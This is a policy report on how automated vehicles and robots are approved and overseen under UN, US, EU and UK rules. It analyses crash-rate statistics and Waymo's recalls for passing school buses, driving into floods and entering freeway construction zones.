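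UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement that the EU, Japan and South Korea apply. The regulation is binding on countries that adopt it, and they recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in Germany should not need a second approval in Japan. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether and how to put it into national law.

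The two texts have largely the same technical content. Both apply to vehicles that do all the driving within an operational design domain, including Level 3 cars, whose driver must take over when asked. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, but not humanoids or pavement delivery robots.

The central requirement is that the system be free of unreasonable risk and perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers, quotes this wording from section 3.1 of the draft GTR. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes the adopted requirement in similar terms.

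Manufacturers have to provide several kinds of evidence that an automated vehicle is safe. They need a safety management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities covering the vehicle from development until it leaves service. They must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the tests are credible. They must also write a safety case. After release, they must monitor the fleet and report serious events to the authorities, and each vehicle must record data about its automated driving.

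### What an assessor examines

Under Regulation No. 185, a type-approval authority assesses this evidence. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's account of the draft GTR suggests the following sequence.

1. The assessor audits the safety management system, for example by checking who can stop a release and how the company controls its suppliers' work.
2. The assessor examines the test environments. For a simulator, this includes how well its results match reality and even the qualifications of the people who run it.
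3. The assessor reviews the safety case and looks for claims that the evidence does not support.
4. The authority may run its own confirmatory tests, in simulation, on a track or on the road.

If a manufacturer claims that its car yields to pedestrians at night, the assessor could ask which pedestrians the tests included. The assessor could also compare ten simulated stops with the same stops on a track, then test the car on an eleventh case that the manufacturer has not seen.

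An assessor who reads only the documents could miss what the Nimrod's reviewers missed, so assessment requires people who understand simulation and machine learning. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation claims that no country yet has the technical capacity to review safety cases in the depth the draft describes. A shortage of qualified assessors is plausible, because the same specialists can work for the developers. However, the Alliance's members would prefer not to need approval in advance, which gives them a motive to stress the difficulty.

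### Why there are few pass-or-fail tests

Older vehicle rules often specify a test and a required result, such as a maximum stopping distance. The new rules do this much less. Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, told the World Forum in March 2026 that the new rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reproduces the session report on its page *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

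This choice makes sense because a car could pass every test on a short list and still fail fairly often, and manufacturers could overfit to a published list. Another advantage, according to Sidley, is that countries with different legal systems can use the same framework. OICA, the international association of carmakers, praised the drafts for bridging the two treaties.

A drawback of the GTR is that it leaves unclear what counts as good enough. Sidley notes that it sets no quantitative performance requirements, only broad commands such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that no system can guarantee this, because sensors can be blocked and other people behave unpredictably. The word "cause" softens the command, since a car that someone else rams has not caused the crash, but the assessor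 then has to judge who was to blame.

The "competent and careful" driver is also hard to define. In May 2026, the UK proposed guidance that would let manufacturers compare their car with a model of a reference driver or judge its behaviour directly, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). In a later draft, which the site summarises under the same title, manufacturers are asked to explain their approach, and no single approach is presumed to be better.

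A small difference in the reference driver can reverse the result. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph), and the car needs 33 m to stop.

| | Response time | Braking | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference driver A | 1.0 seconds | 6 m/s² | 28 m | Stops in time |
| Reference driver B | 1.5 seconds | 6 m/s² | 35 m | Hits her at 17 mph |
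| Automated car | 1.35 seconds | 6 m/s² | 33 m | Hits her at 13 mph |

A car may be worse than one reference driver and better than another. If one authority accepted the weaker driver as the reference, its approval could allow the car into countries whose own assessors would have insisted on the stronger one. Common guidance on choosing the reference driver therefore matters as much as the wording of the rule.

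The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports the GTR despite having criticisms of it. The group wants measurable criteria, but suggests that US regulators rely on the "absence of unreasonable risk" until researchers develop them. That phrase contains no number either, so relying on it would give manufacturers more freedom without solving the problem the group complains about. Its objection to the open-ended number of scenarios is stronger, because the draft requires manufacturers to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without saying how many are enough.

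Work on the gaps has already begun. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a UK paper that found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment provision. A Japanese paper deals with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model turns sensor data into driving decisions. Such systems make it harder to find out why a car did something, and Japan wants to work out whether they need separate requirements.

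### When the UN rules take effect

The United Nations (2026) sent the text of Regulation No. 185 to the treaty's members on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. In June, UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month.

Guidance on how to interpret the Global Technical Regulation will probably come later. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the World Forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027. The first manufacturers to apply could therefore spend about two months working from a draft. However, the EU has had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

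GTR No. 26 has no direct legal effect on any country's roads. China is preparing a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions, according to its representative in a session reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The United States voted for the GTR. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each member is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the GTR, and to give written notice if it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules.

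### What US vehicle standards cover

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors, windscreen wipers and seat belts. No federal standard yet tests how well an automated system drives, so a car can meet every existing standard and still be unable to recognise a cyclist.

The windscreen wiper standard exists to give a human driver a clear view. In March 2026, NHTSA proposed to drop it for automated vehicles without manual controls, which is sensible if nobody needs to look through the windscreen. The cameras on these vehicles still need a clear view in heavy rain, but the standard does not cover them.

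Because federal rules focus on equipment, Tesla's Model Y, which has a steering wheel and pedals, can serve as a robotaxi without a federal exemption, while a vehicle with identical driving software and no steering wheel may need one. Without a steering wheel, nobody on board can take over if the software fails, but a passenger in the back seat of a driverless Model Y could not take over in time either.

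### How Zoox obtained an exemption

Zoox first tried to self-certify its robotaxi, which has two facing benches and no driving controls. The Business Times' *Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi service* reports that NHTSA investigated and Zoox withdrew its claim. The company then asked for an exemption from the standards its vehicle could not meet.

NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains how such exemptions work. The agency publishes the application, takes public comments and announces its decision. It can grant an exemption on four grounds, one of which is that the standard would stop the company from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as vehicles without an exemption. NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest.

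In the past, NHTSA rarely attached conditions, and when it did, they stayed the same for the life of the vehicle. Since June 2025, it has been able to issue an initial operating authorisation and change it later. For example, it could allow a robotaxi only on streets with a 35 mph limit, then add faster roads after a year without serious problems, or withdraw them if problems appear. This suits software that changes often, provided the agency has enough staff to examine each change.

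NHTSA approved Zoox's application on 30 July 2026. Zoox had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025, and the approval allowed it to charge for them once it also had state and local permission. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposed the plan. Its general counsel, Peter Kurdock, said there "really was no data behind the promises".

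The exemption process at least gave the group a chance to object before the decision. It also puts Zoox under closer federal supervision than a company that converts ordinary cars. But it limits deployment to 2,500 vehicles a year, and Amazon hopes to build as many as 10,000. The limit reduces the harm a wrong decision could do, although it restricts safe vehicles as much as dangerous ones.

### The audit of Tesla's Cybercab

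Tesla took the other route with the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It had not applied for an exemption when it opened Cybercab rides to the public in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. Within hours, NHTSA announced an audit of about 1,000 of the cars to find out how Tesla had decided that they met the federal standards. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, had said earlier that year that the limit of 2,500 would not apply to the Cybercab, but gave no details.

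Tesla followed the normal US procedure when it self-certified the Cybercab, as Stan points out in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026). The dispute is over whether a car can comply with standards that specify controls it lacks. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Reuters that no reasonable interpretation of the standards would allow it.

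NHTSA's proposals seem to support Brooks. In June 2026, the agency proposed changing the brake standard to distinguish vehicles with manual controls from those without. It would have less reason to do so if the existing text already allowed cars without a brake pedal. But former NHTSA officials told Reuters that the agency has not always won when manufacturers took such disputes to court. Koopman expects that Tesla could put many Cybercabs on the road while a dispute lasts for years.

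The audit of the Cybercab's pedals and mirrors cannot answer the main safety question, which is how well the car drives. Compliance would not show that the car can detect a child behind a parked van, and a car found in violation might still drive well. The audit also cannot settle the disagreement between Tesla, which says its driving software is up to ten times safer than human drivers, and former employees, who told Reuters that it still struggled with basic manoeuvres.

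### Planned federal standards and state permits

NHTSA asked for ideas about rules on driving performance in *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), and on 10 March 2026 it announced that it was starting work on binding requirements. By the end of July it had not reported a specific proposal.

A US federal standard is harder to write than the UN rules were, because the law requires it to be practicable and stated in objective terms, so that a manufacturer can test its own vehicle and know whether it passes. A requirement to be "competent and careful" would probably not qualify. A requirement to stop for a dummy that crosses at 5 km/h from behind a parked car could qualify, but the software might pass that test and still fail to stop for a real child who runs. A workable system might use such tests as a minimum and require a safety case for everything else. The Alliance for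 Automotive Innovation accepts that NHTSA could require a safety case through a separate regulation, but opposes review before release.

NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, and the topics include safety cases and remote assistance. GlobalAutoRegs lists 31 July 2027 as the closing date for comments. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's powers and replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework.

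For now, states largely decide whether a robotaxi may operate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial deployment, while the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. The department can also suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise. Texas introduced a state authorisation under a 2025 law, but bases it largely on a company's own statements, for example that its vehicles can obey traffic laws and stop safely if the system fails.

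A company can face demanding questions about its driving in one state and very few in another. Cities often have the least power, although their fire crews and bus drivers deal with stranded cars. San Francisco's mayor had to ask the state to act after gridlock on the Fourth of July.

### Robots under EU machinery law

Humanoids, delivery robots and robot arms fall outside the UN vehicle rules. In the EU, they come under the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027. It lets the makers of most machines certify their own products by assessing the risks, compiling a technical file, signing a declaration and attaching the CE mark.

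Some machines need an outside assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to do this work. These include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure a safety function. They also include machines with such systems built in, but for those machines the notified body has to assess only the built-in systems.

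| Hypothetical care-home robot | Outside assessment under these rules |
|---|---|
| A neural network recognises cups, and a conventional laser scanner stops the robot near people | Probably not needed |
| A neural network decides when to stop for people, and keeps learning in use | Needed for the stopping function |
| The same network, but it stops learning before sale | Depends on how authorities read "self-evolving" |
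| A neural network keeps the robot balanced | Depends on whether balancing counts as a safety function |

The last two rows matter for humanoids. A maker could argue that a network with fixed weights does not evolve, although its behaviour comes from training data that nobody can inspect completely. A maker could also describe balancing as ordinary walking, but anyone standing beside an 80 kg robot depends on it to stay upright. A broad interpretation would protect the public better in both cases, but it would create more work for notified bodies that may have little experience with such networks.

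The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, such as managing training data, keeping records and allowing human oversight. Changes to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed many of these duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Those for AI built into regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. A robot's learned safety functions will therefore not have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties for at least the first 18 months that the Machinery Regulation applies. A notified body is still needed where the Machinery Regulation requires one.

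National traffic laws and local authorities determine whether a robot may use a public pavement. A CE mark alone does not give that permission, so a delivery company may have a lawful machine but nowhere to operate it.

### The careful and competent driver in the United Kingdom

The standard in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is worded almost identically to the one in the UN rules. The government must write safety principles intended to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The Act sets no crash rate, so how strict the standard is in practice will depend on the principles and how officials apply them.

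The Act regulates driving as well as equipment. A vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and an authorised company must take responsibility for how it drives. If the vehicle runs without anyone on board who could take over, a licensed operator must also manage the journey. If an authorised vehicle runs a red light while driving itself, regulators can act against the company, whereas the police can prosecute a human driver who does the same.

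The British government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. It brought forward a permit scheme for passenger services so that small trials could start from spring 2026. Trials of taxi-like services also need the consent of the local licensing authority, which gives British cities more influence than San Francisco has.

### Requirements by jurisdiction

| Jurisdiction and route | Evidence required | Assessor | Duties after release |
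|---|---|---|---|
| Countries applying UN Regulation No. 185, expected from January 2027 | Safety management system, credible tests and a safety case | Type-approval authority, before release | Monitor the fleet, report serious events and record driving data |
| United States, self-certification | The manufacturer's evidence that the equipment meets federal standards | The manufacturer, with possible NHTSA audits afterwards | Report certain crashes and correct safety defects |
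| United States, exemption | A legal ground, such as equal overall safety, and a public benefit | NHTSA, after public comment | Follow the operating terms and report certain crashes |
| California | Applications for testing, deployment and passenger service | Two state agencies | Report to the agencies and keep to the permit conditions |
| United Kingdom, full system planned for late 2027 | Evidence that the vehicle drives safely and legally | Government authorities | The authorised company remains responsible for how the vehicle drives |
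| EU, machinery with self-evolving safety functions, from January 2027 | Risk assessment, technical file and tests | Notified body, for the learned safety function | Keep safety records and correct machines that prove dangerous |

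## Releasing in stages, measuring harm and correcting faults

A permit lets a company operate its machines among the public, but the company usually decides how quickly to release them. In a staged release, it widens the operating conditions one step at a time, measures the results, and goes back a step if they are bad. People are still exposed to hazards the tests missed, but fewer people are exposed at first, and the company may find those hazards while the fleet is small.

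### What to widen and when to retreat

Waymo moved onto freeways in stages. In 2024, a California regulator allowed its cars to drive at up to 65 mph in parts of Los Angeles and the Bay Area, although the company had no immediate plans to use highways, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*. In Phoenix, its cars first drove on freeways with a safety driver on board, then with employees as passengers, and then with paying customers, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. In November 2025, Waymo offered freeway trips to some of its riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area.

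Each kind of widening brings different dangers, so each needs its own measurements. A plan might look like this.

| Condition widened | What changes | Measure before the step | Reason to retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Unfamiliar junctions, signs and road users | New kinds of surprise per 1,000 supervised miles | Surprises stay more frequent than in the old area |
| Speed | Longer stopping distances and harder impacts | Detection distance compared with stopping distance | A car enters a closed lane |
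| Weather | Less grip and poorer sensor data | Missed objects and braking distances in rain | A car drives into deep water |
| Fleet size | Rare failures appear, and many cars may need help at once | Time to clear a staged mass stoppage | Blocked lanes stay blocked beyond an agreed time |

Raising a car's speed from 30 to 65 mph is a larger step than it may seem. The car has 4.7 times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed, and with a one-second delay before braking at 4 m/s², it needs 135 m to stop instead of 36 m.

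A company learns more if it changes one condition at a time. If it adds rain and freeways in the same month and crashes increase, it won't know which to withdraw. It also has to calculate the crash rate for the new condition separately. Suppose freeways account for 5% of a fleet's miles and the crash rate there is three times the rate elsewhere. The overall rate rises by only 10%, which random variation could easily hide.

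The company should decide what will make it retreat before the stage begins, because afterwards it can always dismiss a bad event as exceptional. Suppose 100 cars in a new city each drive 150 miles a day, covering 2 million miles in about 19 weeks. If human drivers have 4.06 reportable crashes per million miles, they would have about eight over that distance. A fleet with a rate of 1.28 would have two or three. If the company agrees to retreat at the sixth crash, a fleet with the human crash rate has an 82% chance of triggering the retreat, while the safer fleet has a 5% chance of doing so needlessly.

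### The Insurance Institute's study

Those two rates come from a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years. They counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers.

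| Place | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |
| All four | 68% lower |

Per mile, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes and 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes than human drivers. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often. The last figure is reassuring because a car that brakes unnecessarily should get hit from behind more often.

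Random variation alone cannot explain the overall difference. The typical random error in a count is roughly its square root, so for 64 crashes it is 8, and

95% interval ≈ (64 ± 1.96 × 8) / 50 million miles = 0.97 to 1.59 per million miles

An exact calculation gives 0.99 to 1.63. Even at the top of this range, the cars' crash rate was 60% below the human rate.

The same 50 million miles are too few to compare the fleet's death rate with that of human drivers. At the US rates for those years, human drivers would be expected to kill 0.6 or 0.7 people over that distance, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had about an even chance of killing nobody. By the rule of three, even a record with no deaths would show only that the death rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, which is four or five times the human rate. The drop in injury crashes makes a high death rate less likely but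 can't rule it out.

The result for Austin is too uncertain to be alarming or reassuring, because Waymo began only limited operation there in 2024. If its cars had driven 1 million miles in the city and crashed four times, for example, the 95% interval would run from 1.1 to 10.2 crashes, or from about a quarter to two and a half times the human rate. More data reduces this uncertainty only gradually. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) used data on 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles to study how insurers should estimate a city's crash rate. It found that the city's own record should receive only 12% to 46% of the weight in the estimate, with the rest going to experience elsewhere.

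### Unequal reports and missing miles

Comparing robotaxis with human drivers is difficult because their crashes are reported under different rules. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, while US robotaxi companies must report theirs to NHTSA. Until 2025, they had to report even incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside on a car park ramp. The IIHS researchers therefore kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the 736 crashes from all companies.

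Deciding which crashes were reportable involves judgement, but the decisions would have to be very wrong to reverse the result. Even if the true number of reportable driverless Waymo crashes were double the number found, the rate would be 2.56 per million miles, still 37% below the human rate. The comparison may even overstate Waymo's crash rate relative to that of human drivers, who often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would report.

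Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury figure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of driverless cars in crashes had no passengers, so there were fewer people to hurt. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes compared, in 44% of the driverless crashes with a passenger aboard, and in 66% of the crashes with human drivers. Applying the ratio of 44 to 28 to the IIHS result would lower the 81% reduction to roughly 70%, which is still large. This correction is rough because the two studies cover different companies and select crashes differently.

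The same paper describes other ways the federal data can mislead. In 791 crashes, a tow truck removed only the robotaxi, and in 159 it removed the other party's vehicle. Operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself even if the damage is slight, so a count of tows exaggerates how severe the crashes were. Companies also record driverless operation differently. Waymo enters "none" for the operator, whereas Cruise entered a remote one, so selecting "none" returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

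No national rule requires companies to publish their driverless mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, but other companies release little or nothing, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. A competitor with ten crashes might have driven 10 million miles or 1 million. The IIHS study warns that its findings may not apply to other companies, or to new areas that Waymo enters.

Waymo's own later figures cover far more driving. It reported 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. In June 2026, it claimed 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites a more recent claim of 95%. These figures are compatible with the 68%, which covers many minor crashes. But Waymo chose the benchmark, and serious injuries are so rare that small choices about which crashes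 to count can affect the percentages.

Some independent evidence supports the direction of these claims. An early study by Waymo researchers, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as the IIHS figure. An insurance study of 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims. That figure rests on only two injury claims, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 99%.

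Raw accident totals can overstate the risk of a growing fleet. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

### Faults behind the average

Even an accurate crash rate leaves out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. Recall filings reveal some of it. A recall need not take any car off the road. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that US law requires a manufacturer to file one for a safety defect even if it has already fixed every car with a wireless update.

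| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Software update, finished in December 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses | Software update, 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Spring 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for floods on faster roads | Limits on weather and places from 20 April; final remedy not ready in May |
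| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Software update, 16 to 29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving; final remedy not ready |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove on after losing sight of an officer who had stopped it | Software update, finished on 6 November 2026 |

The flood recall followed an event in San Antonio on 20 April 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but still drove into the water and was swept away. The software had detected the water, so the fault lay in its response. Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo car had needed rescuing from high water on 4 April.

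Waymo narrowed the operational design domain on the day of the second event, using weather controls and changes to its maps. This was reasonable, but map changes can only keep cars away from places where someone expects flooding. In May, the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

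The freeway failures followed a similar course. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars received information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving the next day, began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June.

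Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 more times. On 5 November, three of them drove into a construction closure near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states.

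The June update did not solve the problem. There were 13 events in 38 days before it and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. Waymo may have driven many more freeway miles in the second period, so the counts alone don't show whether the update reduced the rate per mile.

The hand-signal recall concerns a collision on 8 May 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that an officer directing traffic stopped the car, other vehicles briefly hid the officer, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the officer was temporarily hidden. A human driver who lost sight of the officer for a second would still remember the instruction. The fault resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's past positions.

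Police, firefighters and road crews often change a road's normal rules. In its letter of 8 July 2026 on emergency scenes, NHTSA listed cases in which driverless cars from several developers failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. News Anyway reports that the agency planned to meet the developers by the end of that month to hear their solutions. The previous autumn, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had called a school bus incident an "edge case", according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. A large fleet encounters school buses and road works every day, even though they are rare per mile.

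### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) states that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran into the street from behind one of those vehicles. NTSB investigators found from video that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked. The child had minor injuries.

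Waymo said that its car slowed to below 6 mph before the impact and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. If its figure is right, braking removed about seven-eighths of the car's kinetic energy. But Waymo's comparison with a human driver covers only what happened after the child appeared, and NHTSA is also asking whether the car should have been going more slowly outside a school.

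That question matters because, by a rough calculation, going about 1 mph slower might have prevented the collision if the child had run out at the same distance. Over a fixed distance, steady braking reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6², or 253, so a car that started braking at the same point from √253, or 15.9 mph, would have stopped just as it reached the child. Reacting quickly and approaching cautiously are separate abilities, and a test that starts with a child already in the road checks only how quickly the car reacts.

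### The school-bus remedy

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. The history of Waymo's failures to do so shows how hard it can be to confirm that a fix has worked.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo widely deploys a software release from August |
| 22 September | First known failure: a car slows to 5 mph, then passes the bus |
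| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue an urgent update |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the update across the fleet |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 January 2026 | Another car passes a school bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the remedy was adequate |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to an interaction between two functions. Its cars already moved out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on. Waymo knew of 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November, but no collisions.

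The Austin school district documented 19 violations in all. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025). The Robot Report reports that five of these came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses picked up and dropped off children. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

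The January failure had a different cause. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. An update that corrected only the original fault would not have prevented this.

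The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles in November 2026. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the remedy. The later period was much longer, so the remedy may still have reduced the rate of incidents. For example, if there had been 10 incidents in the nine weeks before installation was complete and 12 in the following 36 school weeks, most would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate had fallen by 70%.

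Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is not public. Outsiders therefore can't work out the actual change. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This suggests some improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer records the offence.

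### How to test a fix

Waymo decided on the update on 30 October and began installing it six days later. Moving quickly was valuable because its cars were passing buses in the meantime, but the short interval limited what Waymo could learn from road data.

In January 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). If the number was 3,000 a week, the 12 citations over seven weeks would mean about one failure in 1,750 encounters, ignoring unrecorded failures. The fleet would have had about 5,100 encounters in the 12 days it took to install the update. Even if every car had run the new software throughout those 12 days without a failure, the rule of three would exclude only failure rates above one in 1,700, which is about the rate before the fix. Confirming a tenfold improvement would have required over 52,000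 encounters without a failure, which would have taken more than 17 weeks.

Developers therefore need other evidence before they put the whole fleet back on the same streets. They could test for the school-bus fault as follows.

1. Reproduce the failure with the old software. If the simulated car doesn't pass the bus, the simulator is missing something and a pass by the new software means little.
2. Vary the scene, for example with a bus coming the other way, a second bus behind it, low sun, or other drivers going past.
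3. Test the opposite error. A car that always waits near a bus might block an ambulance, which is the problem the original feature was meant to prevent.
4. Include the remote staff. If cars ask about one bus in ten and the staff are right 99% of the time, 3,000 buses a week still produce three wrong answers.
5. Repeat the older tests for everything the changed code can affect.
6. Install the update on part of the fleet, keep the rest away from school buses, and set in advance how many encounters without a failure are enough.

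For the fourth problem, the car could remain stopped whenever its own cameras still detect a stop arm, whatever the remote worker answers. It would sometimes wait needlessly behind a broken-down bus, but that is a minor drawback when children may be crossing.

Step five matters because a general change to the software's predictions in the August release altered how the cars behaved around school buses. Developers therefore need to recheck part of the safety case after every update. They can keep using old braking tests if the brakes and their controls are unchanged. But if an update changes how the software predicts movement, they need to recheck every claim that depends on those predictions, such as those about yielding to pedestrians or making way for fire engines.

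The crash record also needs to be matched to software releases. The IIHS study ends in 2024, so its 50 million miles include none driven by the release that began passing school buses in September 2025.

Koopman thinks the problem lies in Waymo's process for validating fixes. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* (June 2026), he argued that Waymo had kept operating after quick fixes for school buses, floods and construction zones, and that more incidents followed each time. He noted that the recalls came only after prominent news stories, though he conceded that this doesn't prove the stories caused them. The freeway incidents that autumn strengthened his case because they followed a full recall, not just a quick fix.

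### Does a low crash rate justify wider release?

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, said after the IIHS study that "progress, not perfection" must be the standard. At the study's rates, replacing 100 million miles of human driving with Waymo's would prevent about 278 reportable crashes. Human drivers also break the rules that Waymo's cars break. On 12 January in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same school bus that a Waymo car passed. A city that banned robotaxis for such failures could have more crashes and still have drivers passing school buses.

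Others think the failures show that Waymo expanded too soon. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues that American freeways have construction zones every day, so a service that couldn't reliably detect them was not ready. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, wants companies to meet a higher standard before widespread use. California approved the expansion of Waymo's permitted areas on 21 November 2025, five weeks after the federal school-bus investigation began.

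The crash rate is strong evidence for continuing the kind of service it measured, mostly driving on city streets. It provides little support for freeway service, which opened to the public after the study period. None of the 11 autumn incidents led to a collision, but that shows only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in four such incidents would. A car at freeway speed could kill several road workers.

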